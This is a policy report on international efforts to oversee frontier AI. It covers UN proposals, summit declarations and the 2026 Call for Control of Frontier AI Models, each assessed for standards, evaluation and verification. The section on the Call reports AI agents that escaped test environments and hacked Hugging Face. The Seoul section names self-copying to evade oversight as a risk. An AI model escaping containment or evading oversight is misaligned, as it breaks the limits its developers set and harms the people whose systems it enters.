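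In 2025 the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, and a 40-member scientific panel to assess AI. Neither can test a model without the developer's agreement or check whether a company has kept a promise.

By Guterres's account, the advisers' condition looked close to being met by the end of 2026. In November he said that AI systems were behaving in ways "even their developers did not always anticipate", that power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons", and that the capacity to weaponise AI was concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies. He still asked for something much more modest than the stronger institution his advisers had described.

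### September 2026

On 16 September 2026, Guterres told reporters that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News as *UN chief urges global AI cooperation*. A few days earlier, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had proposed that companies and governments coordinate a slowdown in AI development. Guterres wanted the countries with the greatest frontier AI capacity to establish contact, exchange information and agree on common guardrails. This was mainly a request to the United States and China. Middle powers would join later, at an international summit that he wanted held "at the right moment" with governments, companies, scientists and civil society.

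He also spoke of "identifying when increasingly powerful systems may require stronger safeguards". That is close to a capability threshold, but he did not say who would identify that point or whether states would then have to meet. Guardrails are standards, and the countries with the leading developers could agree on them without letting anyone check compliance.

In his last address to the General Assembly, on 22 September, the Secretary-General urged leaders to regulate AI (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*) and to reform UN institutions that he thought were struggling. That month he welcomed the idea of an institution "enabling verification", which the Call had put to UN members on 21 September.

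The Secretary-General's welcome of this proposal is the clearest support he gave to verification, a more exact word than the "monitoring" of 2023. He was again supporting other people's ideas, as he had in 2023 when he welcomed calls from unnamed states. This fits his view that only governments can create such a body. It also means that his support can be no more specific than the proposal, and an institution that "enables" verification might only develop methods for others to use.

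### The Bridgetown summit

The UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Organisers expected about 150 participants, including ministers from Norway and Finland, company leaders and heads of AI safety institutes. They left military uses of AI off the agenda and planned no negotiated outcome, according to a UN preview that Global Issues reprinted as *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

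News reports give two versions of Guterres's request that day. In The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, he called on states to draw up a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within the next year, "backed by independent, credible oversight" in the newspaper's words. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, a Romanian report based partly on AFP, quotes him to the same effect. In a UN news story, republished by allAfrica as *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he announced a call "from Bridgetown" for states to "begin discussions" on the framework. A government that opened talks in late 2027 would have met this milder request but not the first. The stronger request was probably his personal appeal, and the milder one what he felt able to announce on behalf of the meeting.

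The framework has six parts, according to allAfrica. Guterres wants countries to share safety measures, test models in similar ways, agree on standards and safeguards, and require a minimum of transparency. He also wants independent evaluation and oversight for the most advanced models, and help for countries that could not otherwise apply the other measures. He did not explicitly request independent evaluation in 2023. "Oversight" could include verification, depending on who carries it out and what they are allowed to see.

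Three days earlier, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, had described a framework that countries could use to build their own national AI safety infrastructure. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he said. If he is right, the overseers would work for national governments and might be independent of the companies. But a country with no frontier developer would still rely on officials in the developer's home state, or on whatever access the company gave that country's own institute.

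The framework would settle which cyberattack tests counted for Alder, the invented developer in the first section, and evaluators might run those tests if Alder gave them access to the model. Nobody abroad would gain a right to see the test records, and Alder would face no penalty for refusing access. The transparency requirements might change that if a government wrote them into its own law, but the framework cannot do so itself because it is not regulation.

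There are decent arguments for this limited request. A framework does not need ratification, and treaties on inspection take a long time, as the IAEA's early years showed. Many UN members also lack the staff to use an inspector's report. Gill said that high-income countries had 500 teams for responding to digital security incidents, while low-income countries had only six. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the Global Dialogue in July had never taken part in a discussion on AI. In his opening remarks at Bridgetown, reported by the Emirati news agency WAM (2026), he rejected a single model for all countries and asked for comparable assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents. He also proposed a global fund to pay for training and expertise.

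This reasoning works well for countries that cannot yet test a model, but much less well for those that can. Britain has the staff, the tests and a respected institute, yet Anthropic reportedly still withheld Mythos 5.1 from it. More capacity would not have gained Britain access. Germany, Canada or Japan could follow every part of the Bridgetown framework and also be refused.

The summit's own text appears to focus mainly on investment. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity as urging governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to spend more on AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power. That is benefit-sharing, which falls outside the five functions.

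Set against the five functions, Guterres's requests look like this:

| Request | Standards | Evaluation | Verification | Compelled access | Convening at a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023: agency inspired by the IAEA | Implied | Not mentioned | Implied | No | Implied |
| July 2023: new UN entity | Yes | Not mentioned | "Monitoring", undefined | No | No |
| September 2026: common guardrails, and a welcome for an institution | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, in others' words | No | Partly: leading AI states should talk |
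| November 2026: risk management framework | Yes | Yes | "Oversight", undefined | No | No |

The compelled access column is the same in every row because Guterres did not ask for a right of entry. He may have thought that an agency like the IAEA would naturally have one, but governments could agree with him without taking a position on it.

### How governments answered

During the Secretary-General's time in office, the number of leaders who raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly's high-level week rose from three in 2017 to 135 in 2026, by Gill's count. But raising a concern commits a government to very little. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the Call, the only text Gill mentioned that proposes an institution.

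Finland and Norway responded most directly to Guterres, since they had written the proposal he welcomed and sent ministers to his summit. Lulu Ranne, a Finnish minister, said afterwards that the summit had heeded the Call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Finland has an obvious interest in that interpretation, but Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, gave it some support when she said that participants had urged backing for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. In the remarks Xinhua reported, she did not describe an institution or mention verification.

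Mottley's demands went further than Guterres's in one respect. Asked in a public conversation with him, she agreed that an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. She said the power to stop should be "a condition of the sale". Barbados is not usually counted among the middle powers, but a middle power could write the same condition into its contracts with suppliers without waiting for the UN. The condition would not give the government any information about the model before an emergency, and a small country may find that a supplier would rather lose the sale than accept it.

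President Macron of France responded with a video message promoting his own Paris declaration. Of the two main home states, the United States planned to send a senior diplomat to the meeting and China was expected to send experts. Neither country would be asked to sign anything there.

### Who comes next

Guterres said at Bridgetown that he would recommend his successor pay particular attention to the control of AI. By 4 December 2026, less than four weeks before his term ended, the Security Council had held ten informal votes without agreeing on any of the eight candidates to succeed him, according to an Associated Press report in Business Standard, *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*. A candidate needs at least nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member before the General Assembly can make the appointment.

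Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat nominated by Tonga, had gone furthest in public of the candidates. The headline of AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) summarises her position on 16 September. Her quoted words, which Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026) printed in Lithuanian, are less precise. She said that a third world war would now involve AI as well as nuclear weapons, and that humanity's most important task was to give up those weapons and ensure that AI was regulated. She wanted the United States and China to agree on the technology's future. She did not mention inspectors or an agency, and regulating AI like nuclear weapons could mean many things, from a ban to a hotline. She was far behind in the voting.

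At a debate between candidates for Secretary-General on 23 July 2026, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said that "the diffuse way in which models are developed" makes an IAEA for AI difficult, as quoted in Legit.ng's *UN secretary-general race*. He instead proposed "a collaborative platform to define behavioral rules together", with a human always in control. Of the five functions, this is standard-setting. Grossi's objection deserves attention because of his experience, but it is only partly convincing. Finished models spread easily, but only a handful of companies with very large data centres can develop them at the frontier.

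The other leading candidates had said less about oversight. These are the results of the tenth vote, on 30 November:

| Candidate | For | Against | Permanent members against | Position on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 4 | 2 | Spread AI faster so that digital divides do not widen |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 5 | 1 | Joined the race in October, after the July debate |
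| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 5 | 2 | Warned of young people's worries about jobs and creativity |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 7 | 8 | 3 | Common rules of behaviour; doubts an IAEA for AI |

Among the candidates further back, Olara Otunnu of Uganda came nearest to proposing a new institution. He told the Russian news agency TASS, in *UN secretary-general candidate proposes creating special body on AI*, that he would work to establish a special body whose first duty would be to oversee the UN's own work on AI, rather than AI developers. The body might also create frameworks for safety and governance.

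The United States and China can each veto a candidate for Secretary-General, so candidates have a reason not to campaign on compelled inspections of American and Chinese companies. Or they may simply have had other priorities, since the July debate covered much more than AI.

Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, said the Council might have to make "contingency plans" if the deadlock continued, and some diplomats thought a senior UN official could act as caretaker. Guterres had given governments a year, until November 2027, to produce a framework. A caretaker could keep the meetings going but would have little authority to press the United States or China for the independent oversight Guterres wanted.

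## What joint government texts said about verification before September 2026

Groups of governments had been publishing joint texts on frontier AI for almost three years when Guterres welcomed an institution "enabling verification" in September 2026. Eight of those texts contain no word beginning with "verif", and none of the eight contains "inspect" or "audit". They are the Bletchley Declaration and the statement on safety testing from the same summit, the guiding principles and code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima process, the Seoul Declaration with its annex, the Seoul ministerial statement, the New Delhi declaration, and the growth statement from the G7 summit at Évian.

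That count leaves out the UN's Global Digital Compact and the Paris summit statement of February 2025, which matter here because of what they set up. Governments can also agree to a check without calling it verification, so a word search can miss it. The texts' wording therefore has to be compared with the five functions.

### Bletchley and Hiroshima, 2023

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration at the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted on 1 and 2 November 2023. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and gave the companies that build them the main responsibility for testing. They also encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous abilities. Under that wording, a foreign government might read the testing plan of Alder, the invented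 developer from the first section, without learning whether Alder had carried it out.

The declaration comes closest to verification when it mentions "appropriate evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing" in a list of what each country's own policies might include. The governments added that their approaches could differ. They used the phrase "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives" four times to describe how they would cooperate. That phrase does not rule out a new agency, but few readers would expect one from it.

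A smaller group went further on the second day. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the leaders of ten countries and the EU met ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and France's Mistral AI. China did not attend this session. The governments recognised that they had a growing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for frontier models, before and after release. This is the evaluation function, in which someone other than the developer tests the model.

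The governments accepted that role only for models "developed within their countries". Alder's home state would ensure that the model was tested, and would plan to share the outcome with countries where Alder intended to sell it, if it could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". A middle power would depend on the home state's judgement of what was safe to share. The leaders added that the arrangement did not reduce the responsibility of governments to protect their own citizens where a model is deployed. A middle power could cite this if it wanted to run its own tests, but the leaders gave it no way to obtain the model.

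Britain had reason to be disappointed when it was left out in the Mythos 5.1 episode of September 2026, because it had launched its institute at Bletchley as its contribution to joint testing. But the leaders had planned to work with other governments only "as appropriate", so leaving Britain out did not break a promise.

Two days before the Bletchley summit, the G7 (the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, with the EU taking part) published two texts from its Hiroshima process. The shorter is the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*. The longer, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, expands the same eleven points into "voluntary guidance" for developers.

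Of the eight texts, the code is the most specific about testing. It covers seven kinds of risk, from weapons and cyberattacks to models that copy themselves, and calls for a mix of internal and independent external tests at several points before release. Under the code, developers should document the tests and try to make their datasets, processes and decisions traceable. If Alder followed the code, it would have most of the dated records an inspector would want.

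Governments undertook to develop proposals for "monitoring tools and mechanisms to help organizations stay accountable", but did not say who would read the records. They were to consult the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and the Global Partnership on AI, a forum of governments and experts. This commitment is the closest any of the eight texts comes to verification, because the monitoring would check whether developers had followed the code. The code's next sentence is more cautious and describes monitoring mechanisms that the governments "may explore".

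In February 2025 the OECD opened a voluntary reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct. Developers answer a questionnaire about their own practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. Publication is useful because a company that lies in public risks being contradicted by rivals or former employees. But a developer would still keep its own records and report on whether it had kept them.

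### Seoul, 2024

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, leaders representing the same ten countries and the EU as the group behind the Bletchley testing statement adopted the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024). The declaration supported efforts to create AI safety institutes and other bodies, including "supervisory bodies". The term refers to institutions that each participant was setting up at home. An annex proposed an international network of institutes and listed what they might exchange, including test methods, datasets and, "as appropriate", information about models and their abilities, limits and risks.

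A country with no frontier developer could learn a good deal about a foreign model through this network. The information would come from another institute, which would have it only if the developer had cooperated.

The leaders also "note" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at the same summit. "Note" is about the weakest verb a government can use in a joint text. The companies promised to set thresholds for severe risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below them. An outside party could in principle have checked such promises, but the leaders gave nobody that task.

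Ministers from a wider group of 27 countries and the EU met at the AI Seoul Summit the next day. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they recognised a growing role in "promoting credible external evaluations for frontier AI models" that were developed in their jurisdictions and could pose severe risks. Promoting evaluations is a weaker commitment than ensuring they take place. But India, Indonesia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which had not been part of the Bletchley testing statement, all accepted this one. China is not among the countries listed.

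The ministers were more ambitious about thresholds. They described two kinds of severe risk: a model that gives non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, and a model that can evade human oversight, for example by copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and academics on where to set the limits, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. This covers about half of the convening function, because the ministers planned to define thresholds but did not undertake to meet if a model crossed one.

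The statement also cited the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for challenge inspections, as law that states must respect when models might help someone make chemical weapons. Nobody proposed using the convention's inspectors or their methods.

### The Global Digital Compact and the Paris statement

The UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. The compact has the widest backing of all these texts and is the only one that promised new UN institutions for AI: a scientific panel and a regular dialogue among governments. In August 2025, the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set the working rules for both bodies. The Assembly adopted this resolution without a vote, so no government had to record an objection.

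The Global Digital Compact's AI chapter is general about the conduct of developers. In it, governments favour transparency, accountability and human oversight, and ask standards organisations to work together on safety and reliability. The governments' decision matched the lighter proposals in *Governing AI for Humanity*, which Guterres's advisers published the same month, and left the stronger option of an agency for later.

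The Seoul ministers had hoped to consider proposals on thresholds at the Paris summit of February 2025, but the summit's final statement contained none. In it, governments noted the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul, promised to continue work on AI transparency, and gave more attention to access, jobs, energy and AI in the public interest. They referred to the UN's planned panel and dialogue but proposed no institution with a role in checking developers.

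The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris statement, while China did. A British spokesperson complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Even without the United States, the main home of frontier AI developers, the remaining governments wrote nothing stronger about verification than they had at Seoul.

### New Delhi and Évian, 2026

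The New Delhi declaration, issued by the AI Impact Summit (2026), has the most signatories of any of the summit texts. They are 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Fortune (2026) initially counted 88 countries and organisations, so some probably joined later. The United States, China, Russia and Britain all endorsed the declaration.

The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "frontier". Most of the text is about spreading AI's benefits through shared tools, training and research. On security, governments recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", along with technical solutions and suitable policies. The reference to industry-led measures is the closest the text comes to verification, and it leaves companies to take the lead. Countries can also choose to use a platform of shared benchmarks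 and good practice. Fortune reported that many had hoped the summit would offer middle powers a way to shape AI, and that some left with mixed feelings.

Finland and Norway both endorsed the New Delhi declaration seven months before they launched the Call. Neither country was listed at Bletchley or in either Seoul text, although the EU's presence gave Finland indirect representation. The two governments that jointly proposed verification therefore had little part in writing the language used at the earlier summits. Their endorsement of the New Delhi text also shows that a government that signs a weak declaration may still support a stronger one.

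The G7 leaders did not issue a separate statement on frontier AI at their summit in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026. According to the G7 Research Group, President Macron said afterwards that the leaders had unanimously adopted nine statements. Focus 2030's summary of the statements by theme listed health, development, smuggling, critical minerals, economic growth and the protection of children online, among others, but none on AI itself.

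The G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), which Egypt, Kenya and South Korea also supported, has one paragraph on frontier models. The leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI, and asked a group of cyber experts to "enhance information sharing and identify best practices". Under the categories used in this report, these requests do not amount even to standard-setting.

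Elsewhere in the same document, the leaders called for the International Monetary Fund to strengthen its surveillance of economic imbalances, and for the Fund and the OECD to "monitor and report on" how the policies of major economies contribute to them. The comparison is not entirely fair to the G7, because the Fund has decades of practice at this and its members accepted the duty when they joined. It does show that the leaders could ask for international monitoring of powerful countries in a communiqué when they wanted it.

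Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, reports stronger wording from Évian. He quotes the leaders as agreeing unanimously to "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models and algorithmic systems, but he does not name the document. The phrase is not in the growth statement. It may come from the G7 leaders' statement on protecting children online, which has a passage on AI chatbots, and "algorithmic systems" would be a natural term for the software that chooses what children see. If so, the leaders endorsed impartial evaluation of products that children use, which is useful but very different from testing a frontier model for cyberattack skills.

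The G7's digital ministers also met in Paris that spring, and the declaration they agreed on 29 May contains a set of commitments on AI safety (G7, 2026). A full account of the group's position would need to include that declaration, but the count of eight covers only the leaders' growth statement from that year.

The pressing question for America's allies at Évian was whether they could use the leading models. Five days before the summit ended, the United States had ordered Anthropic to suspend two of them. Bitter writes that the company shut them down worldwide without advance notice. Leaders then discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give countries outside the United States access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). As a customer, a government in the scheme could run its own cyberattack tests on the version it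 received, but it would not learn what the developer had done before release, and the United States could presumably withdraw the access.

### How the texts compare

In the table, the last column quotes the nearest wording to verification in each text. Entries there without quotation marks are paraphrases.

| Text | Names an international institution? | Uses "verify" or "verification" of developers? | Gives anyone access to models? | Binds anyone? | Nearest wording |
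|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | No new one; a research network | No | No | No | "appropriate evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing" |
| Bletchley testing statement, 2023 | No | No | No right; home states see to external tests | No | "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" |
| Hiroshima principles and code, 2023 | No new one; consults the OECD and Global Partnership on AI | No | No right; developers should use outside testers | No | "monitoring tools and mechanisms to help organizations stay accountable" |
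| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | A planned network of partners | No | No; information "as appropriate" | No | "the sharing of information about models" |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | No new one | No | No right; home states promote external tests | No | "promoting credible external evaluations for frontier AI models" |
| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | Yes: a scientific panel and a dialogue | Not counted | No | No | Transparency and human oversight of AI systems |
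| Paris summit statement, 2025 | Refers to the UN panel and dialogue | Not counted | No | No | Continued work on AI transparency |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | A voluntary network of science institutions | No | No | No | "industry-led voluntary measures" |
| Évian growth statement, 2026 | None for AI | No | No | No | "enhance information sharing and identify best practices" |

Governments never used the word "verification" in the eight texts, but they did address the idea. In 2023 and again in 2024, they backed verification in the loose sense of having someone other than the developer test the model, with the home state responsible for ensuring that this happened. The Hiroshima promise of monitoring mechanisms addressed verification in the stricter sense of checking whether a developer has kept its word, although it led to a questionnaire. The governments did not give any international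 body the job of checking, and they did not give countries without a frontier developer any right to see a model.

The strongest wording on verification is in the oldest texts, the Bletchley testing statement and the Hiroshima code, which date from the same week in 2023. The two summit texts of 2026 are weaker than either. This may be partly because ten like-minded governments can agree on more than ninety can. However, the Évian leaders were also a small group, and most of the same countries had been at Bletchley.

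### Governments that went further alone

In early June 2023, before the first of these texts appeared, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, was preparing to visit Washington. The British press reported that he wanted London to host an international AI body modelled on the IAEA, which inspects nuclear facilities. He announced a summit that week instead. By late October he was proposing a global panel of experts inspired by the IPCC, the climate research panel, which has no inspectors.

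The Bletchley summit produced a modified version of the panel Sunak wanted, an international scientific report on AI safety whose interim edition the Seoul ministers noted. The summit also led to a British testing institute. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) spoke of "giving people the peace of mind that we will keep them safe". He left office in July 2024, and his successors supported voluntary testing but did not revive the larger idea. His interest in it was reported in the press but never became a formal British proposal, so it does not count as a British government endorsement.

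In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, proposed a body like the climate panel to advise on AI's risks and benefits. The UN's scientific panel largely met that request. Three years later she signed the Call, which refers to verification, so she had moved from wanting better advice to wanting some means of checking.

The Holy See, a UN observer, asked for more than either of them at the time. In September 2023 its representative told the General Assembly that it supported an international organisation for AI to promote the exchange of scientific knowledge for peaceful uses. That purpose resembles the IAEA's work in spreading nuclear technology more than its inspections. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, Pope Francis urged governments to adopt a binding treaty on the development and use of AI.

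The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, came closest to addressing verification. Unlike the texts in the table, it is a treaty and binds the states that ratify it. Each must set up an effective mechanism to oversee compliance, and the parties review the convention's progress together. The Holy See took part in the negotiations. Norway, Iceland and Moldova signed on the first day and later supported the Call.

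The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a useful precedent for a binding agreement on AI among middle powers, and Britain, the United States and the EU signed it too. But it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it exempts activities that protect national security. States may also choose how far to apply its duties directly to private companies. Each party would supervise AI within its own jurisdiction and report to the others, so the convention would not give Norway, for example, the right to examine a model in California.

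### The Red Lines call

Campaigners were less cautious than governments. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on operational limits that AI must never cross, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 200 prominent people signed, including Nobel laureates, AI researchers and the former presidents of Ireland and Colombia, who could no longer commit their governments.

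Enforcement is a bigger demand than verification and depends on it, because nobody can penalise a developer for crossing a line without first establishing that it did. The campaigners could ask for enforcement more easily than a foreign ministry could, since they had no export controls to fear and no company to protect. In their short text, they left the hardest decisions to others, including which body would inspect, whose records it could read, and what would happen if the United States or China refused. At Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, Guterres made a milder request, asking states for a risk framework by November 2027, almost eleven months after the campaigners' deadline.

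## The 2026 Call for Control of Frontier AI Models and the Paris declaration

Finland and Norway published the Call on 21 September 2026. In it, leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could "enable verification", a word that did not appear in eight earlier joint texts by governments on frontier AI. Seven weeks later, OpenAI, Anthropic and a group of governments signed the Paris declaration, which described verification as urgent but did not propose an international institution to carry it out. Five governments signed both documents.

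### What the Call asks of companies

The Call is about 250 words long. The leaders began with the benefits of AI, then warned that capable systems had recently bypassed testing safeguards and entered real computer systems without permission. They named no company. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* linked the warning to OpenAI's announcement in July that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic and Meta had made similar admissions.

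In the English text on the Finnish president's website, the leaders ask companies to develop "transparent safety protocols". These should include independent evaluation and mandatory testing before deployment, and qualified evaluators should have "sufficient access to assess risks".

The leaders asked companies to include a "mandatory" test in their own protocols, which is a strange use of the word because they named nobody who could punish a developer for skipping it. Alder, the invented developer from the first section, could write in its protocol that every model must pass a cyberattack test and then amend the protocol the following month. The signatories could make testing compulsory under their own laws, but the Call includes no request for them to do so.

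The leaders also left open who decides whether evaluators are qualified and how much access is sufficient. If Alder lets evaluators use only the public version of its model, with the safety filters on, they will learn how the product behaves but not what a thief could do with a stolen copy after removing the filters. Alder could still call that access sufficient.

The timing of the testing requirement is a weakness too. The July attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so requiring tests before deployment would not have prevented it. It is also unclear whether the rule would cover a model that a company uses only for its own research, since the company may never deploy it externally.

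This request covers the evaluation function, with voluntary access. Any developer could refuse, and the Call attaches no consequence to refusal.

### What the Call asks of governments

The leaders ask governments and regional organisations to develop and coordinate common standards. They also want more transparency, including "shared reporting of serious safety incidents", and access for countries in every region to scientific capacity, expertise and "trusted evaluation".

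Incident reports do not fit neatly into any of the five functions. They can support verification, because a report that Alder's agents broke into a hospital network might contradict Alder's claim that its model could not do this. But the leaders did not say who reports to whom, how quickly, or what makes an incident serious. A company could choose not to report an incident unless a law required it to, and its home state could choose not to share the report.

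The reference to trusted evaluation is the most useful part for a middle power with no frontier developer. It would give Kenya or Moldova a reason to ask for test results, or for help producing them. Britain was not among the first signatories, but it could have used the same argument over Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which the British institute reportedly did not get to test before launch. But the duty falls on governments, and no middle-power government can hand over an American company's model.

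### The institution

Finally, the leaders asked all UN members to "build on existing international mechanisms" and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Those are three of the five functions. The leaders did not ask for the institution to test models itself or have a right of access.

An ambitious government could take "enable verification" to mean an institution with its own inspectors, while a cautious one could accept an office that publishes testing methods for others to use. The leaders also did not say whether the institution would check companies or, like the IAEA, states.

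A reluctant government could also cite the instruction to build on existing mechanisms. It could propose expanding the UN's scientific panel or its regular dialogue and argue that this meets the request, even though neither can check a developer's claims.

The institution could call states together once it learned that a model had scored above an agreed threshold, but the Call does not ensure that it would learn this. The Call does not ask Alder or outside evaluators to tell a government if Alder's next model scores above the threshold. Governments would share reports of serious incidents, but a high test score may not count as an incident if nobody has come to harm. The institution would learn of the score if the developer or its home state had a duty to notify it, or if its own staff tested the model.

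| Who would act | What the Call asks | Who could refuse | Functions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Mandatory testing and independent evaluation before deployment | Any developer | Evaluation |
| Governments and regional organisations | Common standards | Any government | Setting standards |
| Governments and regional organisations | Shared reports of serious incidents | A developer that does not report, or a home state that does not share | None directly |
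| Governments and regional organisations | Trusted evaluation for all regions | Developers and home states | Evaluation |
| UN members | Explore an institution | Any member | Standards, verification, convening |

### How translations changed the wording

Several news reports made the proposed institution sound stronger than it was. The German-language Swiss financial site cash.ch reported that it would set binding standards and carry out checks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, wrote that it would "verify compliance". In Norway, according to a fact box in Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen's *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (2026), the institution would summon states that cross the limits, whereas the leaders wanted states to meet when a model crossed a threshold.

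Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* described a weaker body that would define common standards and encourage governments to share information about incidents, with no mention of verification.

The Finnish sponsors also varied the wording. In the President of the Republic of Finland's Finnish-language release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), the requests to companies include independent auditing as well as evaluation, while the English text includes only evaluation. Auditing could provide verification, since an auditor could check Alder's test records.

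In the same release, President Alexander Stubb encouraged UN members to take action so that the world would have bodies able to set standards, monitor how others verify them and convene states. "Take action" is stronger than "explore", but monitoring how others verify standards is weaker than verifying them directly. These differences would probably not matter in a speech, but they would in a negotiation, because a government that read about binding standards and another that read about shared information might each believe that the Call supported its own design. The signatories should be held to the English text.

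### Who signed the Call, and when

The Finnish president's page lists 22 signatories at the launch on 21 September.

| Region | Signatories on 21 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nordic countries | Jonas Gahr Støre (Norway), Alexander Stubb and Petteri Orpo (Finland), Mette Frederiksen (Denmark), Kristrún Frostadóttir (Iceland) |
| Rest of Europe | Kristen Michal (Estonia), Friedrich Merz (Germany), Micheál Martin (Ireland), Edgars Rinkēvičs (Latvia), Maia Sandu (Moldova), Rob Jetten (Netherlands), Pedro Sánchez (Spain) |
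| European Union | Ursula von der Leyen (European Commission) |
| Middle East and Central Asia | Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani (Bahrain), Kassym-Jomart Tokayev (Kazakhstan), Hakan Fidan (Türkiye), Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan (United Arab Emirates) |
| Africa | William Ruto (Kenya), Cyril Ramaphosa (South Africa) |
| Asia-Pacific and North America | Anthony Albanese (Australia), Lawrence Wong (Singapore), Mark Carney (Canada) |

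Seventeen of the twenty countries signed through a president or head of government, and Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers. The signatories included eight of the EU's 27 members and two G7 countries, Canada and Germany, but no Latin American countries. The Straits Times called Singapore the only Asian country involved, which overlooks Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

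Three of the seven middle powers that the think tank ECFR names had a signatory at the launch: Australia, Canada and the EU, through the Commission. Britain, India, Japan and South Korea did not. The countries with the most technical capacity were therefore less well represented than the total suggests.

The published totals differ mainly because some count signatories and others count countries. The Finnish release gives 22 leaders from 20 countries, counting both Finns and von der Leyen, who does not lead a country. The Straits Times' count of Singapore, the EU and 19 other countries comes to the same 20 states. On 22 September Stanciuc gave 21 countries and the Commission. This figure probably counts the 21 individuals other than von der Leyen, though a country may have joined overnight. The Greek technology site Infocom gave 22 countries, which is the number of signatures.

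By 20 November, when the UN was preparing for the Bridgetown summit, 32 states and the European Commission had joined. This implies that twelve more states had joined since the launch.

It is unclear whether France signed the Call. Le Monde Informatique reported on 23 September that it had not, and added that a missing signature did not amount to opposition. The French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, had not commented. A day later, ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) also reported that France had "not yet" signed, and suggested that it might want to lead its own text. In November the signatories of the Paris declaration listed the Call among the efforts that had helped lead to it. That implies some approval, but does not commit France to exploring an institution. A later French signature would move France from "hedged" to "endorsed"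 in this report's terms.

### What the sponsors and signatories wanted

Støre went further than the text he had signed when he drew a comparison with the IAEA in an interview with the Norwegian newspaper VG. Stubb went a little further still, telling POLITICO that he personally preferred a new institution like the IAEA within the UN, according to Infocom. He left the form open so that some people's reservations about the UN would not hinder the initiative. He also hoped to bring in the United States and China and thought that some safeguards would serve both countries' interests.

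These remarks help explain the Call's soft wording. A sponsor who wanted inspectors left that request out of the text to get more signatures. The soft wording also let governments with very different ideas of the institution sign on the same day. It will take another negotiation to find out which of them would accept inspectors.

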